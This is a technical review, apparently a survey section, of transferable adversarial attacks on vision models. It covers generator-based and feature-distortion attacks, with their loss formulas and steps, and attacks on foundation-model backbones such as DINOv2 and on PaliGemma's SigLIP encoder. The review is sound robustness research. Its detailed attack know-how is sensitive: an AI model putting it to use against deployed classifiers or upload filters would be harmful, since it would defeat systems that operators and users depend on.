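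ChexNet therefore probably kept some features it learned from the same photographs its target networks were trained on. If so, those shared features could explain the margin over noise, and the test can't show that networks with unrelated training share weaknesses. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a second ChexNet on the same X-rays, starting from random weights, and compare the results.

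The supplement to *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* includes a control that comes close to this. Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two non-overlapping sets of 500 and trained a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 from scratch on each, so networks trained on different sets share no labels or pretrained weights. Attacks trained with the relativistic loss again transferred significantly better than those trained with plain cross-entropy. This suggests that at least part of the effect survives without shared pretraining, though the paper only plots the results and doesn't give the fooling rates. Both sets also consist of everyday photographs from the same collection, so the control is weak evidence about transfer from X-rays to photographs.

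### Is it the images or the classifier?

Nakka and Salzmann repeated the ChexNet test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They also trained generators on the same images against an ImageNet DenseNet-121, which has ChexNet's architecture, so their results show the effects of the training images and the classifier separately. The averages below are for attacks on VGG-16, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet with a budget of 10. They exclude DenseNet-121 as a target because it is also one of the frozen classifiers.

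| Generator's training images | GAP, ImageNet classifier | GAP, ChexNet | CDA, ImageNet classifier | CDA, ChexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics (40,000) | 89% | 61% | 80% | 53% |
| Paintings (80,000) | 73% | 67% | 73% | 58% |
| X-rays (10,000) | 38% | 38% | 36% | 36% |

Using ChexNet instead of an ImageNet model as the frozen classifier makes no difference to these averages when the generator is trained on X-rays. With paintings or comics, ChexNet is a worse surrogate but still useful. The number of images can't explain why X-rays do so badly, since CDA with ChexNet averaged 54% over all five targets when trained on only 10,000 paintings, compared with 35% for 10,000 X-rays.

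A generator trained on X-rays can do poorly on photographs even when it attacks the network it was trained against. A CDA generator trained on X-rays against ResNet-152 fooled that network on only 25% of photographs, while one trained on paintings reached 98%. The X-ray generator had apparently learned changes that disturb the network's response to X-rays but have little effect on photographs. Nakka and Salzmann found a related difference inside DenseNet-121, where paintings activate much the same features as ImageNet photographs and X-rays activate rather different ones. Their generator, which distorts intermediate features, did better, with an average fooling rate of 60% when trained on X-rays against ChexNet.

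The repetition doesn't entirely agree with the original. On DenseNet-121, the only target the two tests share, a CDA generator trained on paintings against ChexNet reached 55% in the repetition and 29% in the original. A different sample of photographs is unlikely to explain this gap, so training details or a different copy of ChexNet probably have a large effect. Nakka and Salzmann give no noise baseline, so the generator's margin over noise is unclear.

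GAP also beat CDA in this test, 59% to 50% over all training sets and targets, although CDA's relativistic loss was meant to help across domains. But CDA did better in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), where generators trained on ImageNet attacked classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. The classifiers' average accuracy was 62% under CDA's attack and 75% under GAP's. The relativistic loss is therefore not reliably better across domains.

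Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, extended the ChexNet test to two newer targets, SimpleViT, which is a transformer, and CLIP. CLIP is especially interesting because it learned from about 400 million pairs of images and texts rather than from ImageNet's labelled classes. CDA generators trained on paintings reached 39% on both models, and those trained on X-rays reached 17% on CLIP and 19% on SimpleViT. There is no noise baseline for either model, so it is hard to tell whether the X-ray generators did better than noise. The paper's baseline figures for ResNet-152 are identical to Nakka and Salzmann's, so they add no independent evidence for that network.

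### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Adversarial training adds perturbed images, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. Naseer and colleagues tested three networks that had gone through a version of this called ensemble adversarial training, which includes perturbations made against other networks. Their generator had learned from paintings against an ordinary Inception-v3. With a budget of 16, it succeeded on 99 to 100% of images against three other ordinary ImageNet classifiers and on 65 to 75% against the adversarially trained ones. Blurring the generator's output slightly before projection raised the latter range to 76 to 85%. The best attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image, also using Inception-v3, reached 37 to 47%. (The blurred comics generator and one rival attack have exactly the same three figures in the paper, which looks like a copying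 error.)

The attacker has to prepare differently for adversarially trained networks. Longer training made the generator stronger against ordinary networks but weaker against adversarially trained ones, so Naseer and colleagues stopped training early for the latter. Blurring helped against adversarially trained networks but hurt against ordinary ones. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of network they face would have to guess which settings to use.

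Nakka and Salzmann also attacked a ResNet-50 trained on PGD examples, the defence that Mądry and colleagues proposed. They used generators trained against SqueezeNet, again with a budget of 16. CDA raised the error rate of the ensemble-trained networks by 26 points on average, but that of the PGD-trained network by only 5. GAP raised them slightly more, by 27 and 6 points. However, the PGD-trained network mislabelled 54% of clean images even without an attack, compared with 25% for the ensemble-trained ones.

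## How can an attack work without knowing the target's task?

The losses in FGSM, PGD and CDA all depend on one of the surrogate's classes. Lowering the score for "dog" directly harms a classifier, but a network that reads text or estimates depth has no such score. Middle-layer attacks distort the surrogate's features partway through the network and don't use its prediction.

Within one network, a large enough distortion is bound to do damage, because the later layers receive only those features, not the image itself. To harm a different network, the attack also needs that network to compute similar features. Lu and colleagues expect early layers to do so, since they detect simple patterns that many vision tasks need. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018) bases its attack partly on the reuse of ImageNet backbones for other tasks,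 so shared pretraining has been part of the reasoning behind these attacks from the start.

### Dispersion reduction

The attack by Lu and colleagues lowers the "contrast" of a feature map, which is the output of a convolutional layer and has high values where the layer has detected something. Lowering the contrast of a photograph makes the objects in it hard to see, so doing the same to a feature map might make them hard to recognise. The attack often uses a VGG-16 layer called conv3.3 (the third layer of the third block), which produces about 800,000 values for a 224 × 224 image. Lu and colleagues measure the contrast, or dispersion, by the standard deviation of these values.

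Starting from the original image, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Run the current image x′ through the surrogate as far as layer k.
2. Compute the standard deviation of all the values in the feature map.
3. Compute its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers the standard deviation.
5. Clip every pixel value to within ε of the original.

The main experiments used 100 steps of size 4 and a budget of 16. An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), used the Adam optimiser for step 4. Neither version needs a label or any information about the target's output.

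### Why a flatter feature map lowers the right score

Lu and colleagues justify the attack with a simplified network. It has n features, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and computes the score of each class by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up the results. The correct class c has the score y_c = w_c · a. If ā is the mean feature, the standard deviation s and its gradient are

s = √(Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1))

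∂s/∂aᵢ = (aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1)s)

A step of size α against this gradient moves every feature towards the mean, and those furthest from it move the most. The correct score changes by

Δy_c = −α · Cov(w_c, a) / s

Here Cov(w_c, a) = Σᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)(aᵢ − ā)/(n − 1) is the covariance of the class's weights and the features. It is positive if the class gives its larger weights to the stronger features, and the score then falls. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 2√(n − 1), which comes from a slip in the gradient. The proportionality is right.)

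For example, suppose a photograph of a dog produces the features 13, 9, 1 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 6. Let the weights be (1, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (½, ½, 1, 1) for "truck", so that the scores are 22 and 13. The covariances of these weights with the features are 10/3 and −5/3. A step of size 9 changes the dog score by −9 × (10/3)/6 = −5 and the truck score by +2.5. The features are now 9.5, 7.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the dog score is still higher, at 17 to 15.5. A second step of the same size makes all four features equal to 6, and the truck score is then higher, at 18 to 12.

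Once all features are equal, each class's score is the mean feature times the sum of that class's weights. If the mean is positive, the same class then scores highest for every image. In this simple model, a completely successful attack would cause the kind of collapse to a single answer that Jiang and colleagues found in detectors of AI-generated images.

The argument has several gaps. After conv3.3, VGG-16 has six more convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with non-linear operations between them. For very small changes to the features, these layers together behave like a single linear layer, but its weights differ from image to image, and the attack's 100 steps may move the features well outside the range where those weights apply.

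A high score doesn't guarantee a positive covariance, although Lu and colleagues treat the two as nearly the same. In the example, a class with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) would score 24 and beat "dog". Its weights have zero covariance with the features, so an attack that made the features equal would leave its score at 24, and it would still win.

The derivation gives a reason why the surrogate's later layers should fail, but it doesn't cover other networks. Experiments are needed to test whether the same pixels also flatten their features.

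### Pushing features away from the original

Naseer and colleagues had earlier proposed a more direct approach, the neural representation distortion method (NRDM), which makes the features of the perturbed image as different as possible from those of the original. They got the idea from a basic iterative attack on Inception-v3. As the number of steps grew, the attack distorted the network's features less and transferred less well to Inception-v4. A version with momentum showed neither decline.

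NRDM has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image. At the original image, the feature difference it tries to increase is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient gives no direction in which to increase it. Dispersion reduction can start from the original image because the features already have some spread to reduce.

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) later presented almost the same algorithm as NRDM, under the name self-supervised perturbation (SSP). SSP allows any measure of distance between features and takes smaller steps, whereas NRDM moves each pixel by the full budget at every step and then clips it. SSP was mainly intended to produce training examples for a defence. The two papers report identical scores, to the second decimal, for the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation network SegNet, so these count as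 one result, not a replication.

The Feature Disruptive Attack by Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, works on every layer at once. It is a different method from the FDA of Inkawhich and colleagues. At each position in the image, it weakens each layer's features that were above the average for that position in the original image and strengthens those that were below it. This assumes that strong features mostly support the current prediction, which Ganeshan and colleagues describe as a usable approximation.

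In the formulas below, F_k(x) stands for the features of image x at layer k.

| Attack | Objective | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion reduction | Minimise the standard deviation of F_k(x′) | One |
| NRDM | Maximise ‖F_k(x′) − F_k(x)‖₂ | One |
| SSP | Maximise d(F_k(x′), F_k(x)), for any distance d | One |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | Maximise Σ_k (log ‖weak features of x′‖₂ − log ‖strong features of x′‖₂) | All |

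The four-feature example shows how these objectives differ. The last two columns use the same weights for "dog" and "truck" as before.

| Features after the attack | Standard deviation | Distance from original | Log ratio, weak to strong | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 9, 1, 1 (original) | 6 | 0 | −2.4 | 22 | 13 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 (flat) | 0 | 10.4 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| 1, 1, 13, 9 (swapped) | 6 | 20.4 | +2.4 | 2 | 23 |
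| 26, 18, 2, 2 (doubled) | 12 | 15.9 | −2.4 | 44 | 26 |

Swapping the strong and weak features does the most harm here, but dispersion reduction scores it no better than leaving the image alone. NRDM scores doubling every feature higher than flattening them, although doubling leaves "dog" as the top prediction. The Feature Disruptive Attack ranks all four cases sensibly, but only because the strong features in this example support the right answer.

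### What the surrogate contributes

Naseer and colleagues tested NRDM on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 and VGG-16 as the surrogate. The attack cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 95% to 5%. A label-based attack with momentum cut it to 17% with the same surrogate and to 44% with ResNet-152. Of the 39-point difference between NRDM and the ResNet-152 attack, 27 points therefore come from the surrogate and 12 from the loss.

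NRDM also did worse than label-based attacks on some adversarially trained networks. One of these, an Inception-ResNet, kept 75% accuracy under NRDM but only 56% under the best label-based attack with the same surrogate. The gap was smaller in the later SSP tests, at 58% versus 54%.

It isn't clear why VGG networks make such good surrogates. Naseer and colleagues suggest that their features may resemble those of adversarially trained networks, and found that adversarial training made a ResNet-50's features more useful for attacks. However, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* found that VGG-19 was a poor surrogate for a different feature-based attack, because disturbing its intermediate features had little effect on those of other networks. The advantage may depend on the attack as well as the network.

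### What remains after a label-based attack

Ganeshan and colleagues provide the best evidence that attacking features has a different effect from attacking labels. They used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given set. When they inverted the deep features of images perturbed by PGD, the results looked much like the original photographs, even though the network misclassified the perturbed images. After the Feature Disruptive Attack, the original content was no longer recognisable in the inverted images.

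In white-box tests on ResNet-152 with a budget of 4, PGD changed 99.5% of labels and the Feature Disruptive Attack changed 97.7%. Before the attack, the network had ranked PGD's new labels about 21st out of 1,000 on average, and the Feature Disruptive Attack's new labels 413th. As in the tests by Ozbulak and colleagues, PGD mostly moved images to classes that the network had already ranked highly.

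To test a different task, the team attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning system whose developers had fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained Inception-v3 for two million steps. The attacker used only the public Inception-v3, with a budget of 8. CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, fell from 103 to 48 under PGD and to 5 under the Feature Disruptive Attack. Replacing the photograph with pure white noise gave a score of 3, so the captions under the Feature Disruptive Attack had almost nothing to do with the images. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the task, but this one did have the target's starting weights. Because the white noise replaced the whole image, it sets a lower limit on the score and doesn't show the effect of random noise within a budget of 8.

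### Why the middle layers?

Jia and colleagues compared three depths in each of two surrogates, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the accuracy of two target classifiers and the mAP of two target detectors under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate and layer | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, shallow (conv1.2) | 52.5% | **29.3%** | 31.8 | 42.3 |
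| VGG-16, middle (conv3.3) | **28.7%** | 34.6% | **18.3** | **33.8** |
| VGG-16, deep (conv5.1) | 35.5% | 44.8% | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, shallow (conv1) | 53.7% | 63.1% | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle (conv3.8.3) | **25.8%** | **34.7%** | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, deep (conv5.3.3) | 28.4% | 41.5% | **20.5** | **38.5** |

The middle layer is best in five of the eight comparisons. On VGG-16 it is usually best by a wide margin, but on ResNet-152 the deep layer works better against both detectors. So the rule that middle layers work best holds fairly well for VGG-16 but less well in general.

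Naseer and colleagues also found that conv3.3 was the best VGG layer for transfer. They believe that earlier layers capture only low-level detail and that later ones are too specific to the surrogate's own classes. Lu and colleagues tested VGG-16 at many depths and offer a more mechanical explanation. Dispersion reduction lowered the standard deviation most in the middle layers, because the pixel budget left little room for change in early layers and the standard deviation was already small in late ones.

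Distorting several layers at once doesn't reliably help. Naseer and colleagues saw no notable gain from it, and it took more computation. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) found that extra layers increased the disturbance throughout the network, but its attacks were targeted, which may require closer control over the features.

### The layer has to come from somewhere

The choice of layer weakens the claim that these attacks need no knowledge of the target. Researchers can't tell from the surrogate alone which of its layers transfers best, so they test the layers by attacking other models. Lu and colleagues compared layers of VGG-16 by attacking YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, DeepLabv3 and FCN on images from the VOC dataset, and their main results use the same four networks and dataset. The attack was therefore tuned on some of the detectors and segmentation networks that were supposed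 to be unseen targets. The tests on Google's services are less affected by this problem because Lu and colleagues chose the layers using other models.

A real attacker could do the same with public models and hope that the layer that works best on them also works best on the target. The table shows how much weaker the attack can be if it doesn't. Someone who chose a ResNet-152 layer by testing on the two classifiers would pick the middle one, which would leave RetinaNet with an mAP of 29.5. The deep layer would have lowered it to 20.5.

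Lu and colleagues suggest getting around this by choosing the layer whose standard deviation falls most during the attack, which requires only the surrogate. However, they show the pattern only for VGG-16, and the size of the fall also depends on how large a layer's values are initially, which has no obvious connection to transfer.

### Attacks on foundation models

Recent work applies the same principle to foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. They often freeze the model's weights and train only a small additional part for each task. The model's final features are then an intermediate layer of every system built on it, and an attacker can download the exact weights that produce them.

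*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between the features of the original and perturbed images, after subtracting the average features of a set of other images. Without the subtraction, the features of unrelated images can point in similar directions, which makes the similarity hard to interpret. The main target was DINOv2, a transformer that divides an image into patches and produces one set of features per patch, plus a "class token" that summarises the whole image. The budget was 8, and the typical change to a pixel value was about 2.5.

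| Change to the image | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression (quality 50) | 95.8% | 81.2 |
| Attack on the patch features | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Attack on the class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Attack using the classifier's loss | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Attack using the segmenter's loss | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The attack on patch features nearly matches each specialised attack at its own task. But attacking the classifier's loss also severely damaged segmentation, so targeting the wrong task doesn't always weaken an attack much if the attacker has the right backbone. The same method lowered DINOv2's retrieval mAP from 82 to below 1 on the easiest set of queries.

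For transformers, the last layer seems to be a good choice. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, disturb both the final features and the attention map, which determines how much each patch draws on the others. In preliminary tests, the last layer's attention map worked best and earlier ones slightly worse. With a budget of only 2, the combined attack fooled three transformer classifiers on 97 to 98% of images without using labels. This is consistent with the results for VGG-16, because features specific to one network are a drawback only when the target is a different network, and here the attacker has the target's own backbone.

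An attacker can also aim for a particular outcome without knowing the task. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) moves an image's features towards those of a chosen "threat image". A system that uses these features should treat the two images alike, whatever labels it uses. The attack worked on encoders from ten self-supervised training methods, which learn from images without labels.

All these results depend on the attacker having the same backbone as the target. When Pulfer and colleagues used one foundation model to attack systems built on another, the attack rarely transferred. It transferred more often between models of different sizes trained with the same method, but still not consistently.

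How the backbone is fine-tuned also affects whether the attack works. The team fine-tuned three foundation models for ImageNet classification and attacked them using the original public weights. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, accuracy under attack was only 10 to 16%. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it was 85 to 92%. However, the Feature Disruptive Attack still ruined Show-and-Tell's captions, even though that model's developers had fine-tuned its Inception-v3 backbone. The developers used a small learning rate, so the weights may have stayed closer to the public ones. The attack also disturbed every layer, not only the last.

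Developers may have good reasons to leave a backbone frozen. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which answers questions about images using a frozen encoder called SigLIP. Using adversarial training to make SigLIP more robust would mean retraining the whole system. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma through SigLIP alone, without using the much larger language model, and PaliGemma's CIDEr score for captions fell from 131 to 16.

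## How far do generators trained on ImageNet reach into other datasets?

A generator trained to distort middle-layer features doesn't need labels from the target's dataset, and once trained it can perturb any image in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues combined these advantages in the Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA). Their attacker has only ImageNet's photographs and a public ImageNet classifier, while the targets classify birds, cars, aircraft, house numbers or small images of everyday objects. This attacker knows less about the target than the attacker in CDA's best-known tests, where surrogate and target were both ImageNet classifiers.

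### Training a generator on features

BIA keeps CDA's generator architecture and clipping but replaces its loss. The frozen surrogate processes the original image x and the perturbed image x′ as far as layer L, and training minimises the cosine similarity of the two sets of features:

cos(f_L(x′), f_L(x)) = f_L(x′) · f_L(x) / (‖f_L(x′)‖ ‖f_L(x)‖)

The similarity is 1 if all features keep their relative strengths, and it falls as the pattern changes. LTP, the feature-based generator that Nakka and Salzmann published in 2021, instead maximises the squared distance ‖f_L(x′) − f_L(x)‖². Scaling all features equally therefore affects only LTP's loss. For example, doubling the four features in the earlier example (13, 9, 1 and 1) gives a squared distance of 252 but leaves the cosine similarity at 1. Swapping the strong and weak features does well on both measures, with a squared distance of 416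 and a cosine similarity of 0.17.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two optional additions. Random normalisation (RN) deals with brightness and contrast, which vary between datasets. The standard deviation of ImageNet's pixel values, for example, is about twice that of SVHN's. During training, RN changes both images before the surrogate processes them:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′)/σ′ + μ

Here μ and σ are ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker draws μ′ from a normal distribution centred on 0.50 and σ′ from one centred on 0.75. ImageNet classifiers standardise their input by subtracting μ and dividing by σ, so the attacker's transformation followed by this standardisation gives (x − μ′)/σ′. Since σ is about 0.225, a typical σ′ of 0.75 cuts the image's contrast to about 30% of its usual level.

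The other addition, domain-agnostic attention (DA), gives more weight to the parts of the image where the surrogate responds strongly. If layer L has C channels, the weights and the new loss are

A = |Σᵢ fᵢ(x)| / C

cos(A ⊙ f_L(x′), A ⊙ f_L(x))

Here ⊙ means multiplication position by position. Both sets of features are multiplied by the weights A, so tripling A at a position multiplies that position's contribution to the dot product by nine. A single channel of an ImageNet classifier may respond to the background of a bird photograph, but the average over all channels tends to highlight the bird.

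### Results on seven datasets

The table shows accuracy after each attack, in per cent. All attacks had a budget of 10 and used VGG-16 as the surrogate. The bird, car and aircraft datasets are "fine-grained", meaning that their classes closely resemble each other. Each of their three columns averages over three classifiers with different backbones.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
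|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 74.3 | 77.6 | 96.0 | 86.9 | 93.6 | 92.1 |
| PGD | 79.6 | 48.0 | 74.3 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 88.9 | 83.7 |
| Dispersion reduction | 72.5 | 39.0 | 72.6 | 93.3 | 81.9 | 90.8 | 86.0 |
| CDA | 66.4 | 32.4 | 72.9 | 92.2 | 67.7 | 77.7 | 64.4 |
| BIA | 57.4 | 22.5 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 47.9 | 59.9 | 45.4 |
| BIA with RN | 52.8 | 20.8 | 67.6 | 88.0 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 38.2 |
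| BIA with DA | 55.2 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 91.8 | 39.5 | 47.7 | 34.7 |

BIA's attention variant lowers average accuracy on the nine fine-grained classifiers from 90.9% to 40.7%. But accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, stays between 88% and 92% under every version of BIA.

Dispersion reduction also attacks VGG-16's intermediate features, but it leaves average fine-grained accuracy at 86.3%. SSP, another feature attack without a generator, reduces accuracy to 66.5%, and plain BIA reduces it to 51.1%. This suggests that the choice of feature loss matters at least as much as the use of a generator.

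Zhang and colleagues give no noise baseline. This probably matters little for the fine-grained classifiers, because even PGD and dispersion reduction, with the same budget, lower their accuracy by only 5 to 7 points on average. It is less clear whether it matters for CIFAR-100. PGD alone lowers accuracy there from 74% to 48%, so the classifier may be sensitive to almost any perturbation of this size.

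Resemblance to ImageNet doesn't fully explain which datasets the attack works on. STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet, yet its classifier loses only 8 to 10 points under BIA. The fine-grained classifiers may be easier targets because of their weights, since developers usually start such networks from an ImageNet model but often train small networks for CIFAR or SVHN from scratch. Image size and normalisation also differ between the two groups. The classifiers for the four coarser datasets standardise pixels with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues offer as one reason RN helps more than DA on these datasets.

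RN's advantage needs qualifying because Zhang and colleagues chose the centres of its two distributions by comparing results on ImageNet and on the target datasets, which a real attacker couldn't do. DA has no settings to tune. The best layer also depended on the target. With ResNet-152, a shallow layer worked best against the coarser datasets and a middle layer against the fine-grained ones, while deep layers were better against other ImageNet classifiers.

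### A different surrogate changes more than a different loss

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other surrogates. The figures are again percentage accuracy after the attack, averaged over either the nine fine-grained classifiers or CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN.

| Surrogate | Fine-grained: BIA | With RN | With DA | Four coarser datasets: BIA | With RN | With DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
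| VGG-16 | 51.1 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 59.9 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| VGG-19 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 42.7 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.1 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| DenseNet-169 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 20.8 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 |

Switching from VGG-16 to DenseNet-169 improves plain BIA by 22 points on the fine-grained classifiers, about twice as much as adding attention to the VGG-16 version. On the coarser datasets, DenseNet-169 is the worst surrogate on average. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* suggests this is because the CIFAR classifiers have VGG-like architectures. DenseNet-169 still has the best result on SVHN, where its RN version leaves 81.5% accuracy.

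An attacker who can't choose between surrogates might train one generator against several at once. Zhang and colleagues trained one against all four and tested it on SENet154 classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Under plain BIA, the classifiers' average accuracy was 37% with all four surrogates, compared with 61% with VGG-16 alone and 34% with DenseNet-169 alone. With attention, it was about 28% for both the four surrogates and DenseNet-169 alone. Combining surrogates therefore mostly protects against choosing a bad one.

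The generator's training images matter too. Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator on 5,794 bird photographs instead of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 bird classifier as the surrogate. The closest comparison is the ImageNet generator trained against ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, plain BIA left 83% accuracy when trained on birds and 65% when trained on ImageNet; on the two larger aircraft classifiers, the figures were 58% and 42%. The bird generator still lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 74% to 44%, so a small, narrow dataset can be enough for some kinds of transfer.

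### What later generators changed

Several later attacks keep BIA's basic set-up but change the training signal. GAMA (2022) and PDCL, the attack in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), add guidance from CLIP's text features. FACL (2024) also separates features by spatial frequency, which distinguishes fine texture from broad shapes. As mentioned earlier, *NAT* reports that FACL lowers accuracy to 44.1%, which is about 7 points below plain BIA's result. The benefit of CLIP's guidance is harder to judge because the later papers discussed here leave GAMA and PDCL out of their tables. One reason for the omission is that CLIP learned from far more data than ImageNet contains, which gives attacks that use it an advantage over attacks limited to ImageNet.

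Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, give the generator a second image as a guide. For an untargeted attack this guiding image comes from a randomly chosen wrong class. Small convolutional layers turn it into a scale α and a shift β, which change the generator's own features f:

f_new = (1 + α) · f + β

The loss combines BIA's cosine similarity with a term that involves 16 guiding images. Li and colleagues describe this term inconsistently. In their text, it pulls the perturbed image towards the wrong class, while in a figure caption it pushes the image away from the guide. The printed formula compares the guiding images with the clean image and omits the perturbed image, so the generator couldn't learn from the term as printed. The formula is probably a misprint, since the term makes a large difference in practice. Without the term, AIM leaves the fine-grained classifiers with 50.5% accuracy,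 close to the 52.7% that the paper reports for BIA. Adding it lowers their accuracy to 40.3%.

AIM's 40.3% is not directly comparable with the 40.7% of BIA's attention variant because the targets were different. The classifiers AIM attacked started at 82.8% accuracy instead of 90.9%, mainly because those labelled as aircraft classifiers were only 71 to 74% accurate. (The text names a flower dataset where the table has aircraft.) So AIM lowered accuracy by 42 points, compared with 50 for BIA's attention variant.

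dSVA (2025) replaces the surrogate. It uses two vision transformers that learned from ImageNet without labels. One is DINO, which learned to give different views of the same image similar features, and the other is MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. The paper's hypothesis is that DINO captures overall shapes and MAE local texture, so an attack on both should disturb more of what a target relies on. Inside a transformer, each image patch has a "query" and a "key", two vectors that determine which other patches it draws on. dSVA lowers the cosine similarity of DINO's keys and MAE's queries in the second-to-last layer, with equal weight on each. An optional attention map plays much the same role as BIA's.

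NAT (2025) returns to VGG-16 and squared distance but attacks one channel at a time, because attacks on a whole layer seem to disturb only a few channels strongly. For channel j its generator maximises

‖f_Lʲ(x′) − f_Lʲ(x)‖²

The chosen layer has 512 channels, and fully training a generator for each would take a great deal of compute. The developers first trained each generator for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet, or 128 hours in total. They then ranked the generators by how well they fooled a DenseNet-121 and fully trained the best 40. An attacker with only one attempt uses the generator ranked first.

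### Testing the claimed progress

*NAT* reports an average fine-grained accuracy of 40.9% after one attempt, against 50.9% for plain BIA. This ten-point gap overstates the progress made in three years, because the comparison omits BIA's attention variant, which had reached 40.7% in 2022 with the same surrogate, budget and datasets. The conditions were nearly identical, since *NAT* used the nine classifiers that Zhang and colleagues had provided, and its score for plain BIA is within 0.2 points of the original.

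The 0.3-point difference between NAT and the attention variant is too small to be meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the attention variant with five random seeds, its results on the three SENet154 classifiers had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points.

The fine-grained tests of BIA, AIM, dSVA and NAT all use the same three backbones: ResNet-50, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101. The table shows how much the ranking depends on the backbone, giving post-attack accuracy in per cent for each one, averaged over birds, cars and aircraft. The BIA figures are from Zhang and colleagues and the rest are from *NAT*.

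| Attack | Surrogate | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | VGG-16 | 24.1 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| BIA | VGG-16 | 33.8 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 51.1 |
| BIA with DA | VGG-16 | 20.9 | 49.2 | 51.9 | 40.7 |
| FACL | VGG-16 | 23.7 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 44.1 |
| NAT, one attempt | VGG-16 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 51.9 | 40.9 |
| NAT, ten attempts | VGG-16 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 18.0 |
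| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 13.1 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 29.2 |
| BIA with DA | DenseNet-169 | 6.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 | 20.8 |

NAT is 8.5 points stronger than BIA's attention variant on SENet154, 9.4 points weaker on ResNet-50, and level with it on SE-ResNet101. Which method leads overall therefore depends on the mix of target backbones. *NAT* acknowledges that all three backbones derive from ResNet and that this may bias the results. None of the fine-grained targets is a transformer.

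dSVA shows a similar trade-off. Its paper gives fooling rates instead of accuracy, and the joint attack on DINO and MAE averages about 70% on the nine fine-grained classifiers. Plain BIA with DenseNet-169 averages 68% in the same table. BIA is far ahead on ResNet-50, at 90% to 64%, and dSVA on SENet154, at 79% to 59%. BIA's attention variant is missing here as well. With DenseNet-169 it lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 20.8% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so it must have changed at least 70% of labels, which puts it level with dSVA or ahead.

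On the coarser datasets, BIA with VGG-19 fools the CIFAR-10 classifier on 39% of images and the CIFAR-100 classifier on 68%, while the best of dSVA's 12 versions reach only 27% and 56%. No version of either attack fools the SVHN classifier on more than 13% of images.

NAT's improvement is much more convincing when the target dataset is ImageNet and only the architecture changes. Across 41 ImageNet classifiers, its top-ranked generator has an average fooling rate of 60.6%, compared with 44.6% for LTP and 42.0% for plain BIA. The comparison again omits the attention variant, which would probably not close the gap, since it beat plain BIA by only 5 points in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests with VGG-16. Transformers remain difficult targets. Across seven of them, the average fooling rate is 25% for NAT and 19% for plain BIA.

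### Ten attempts per image

*NAT* also reports a target accuracy of 18.0% with ten queries. The attacker perturbs each image with ten different generators and sends the target all ten versions. An image counts as correct only if the target classifies every version correctly. This measure suits an attacker who can retry after a failure, such as a user whose upload a filter has blocked. It doesn't apply to an attacker with a single chance, and it shouldn't be compared with the one-attempt scores of other attacks.

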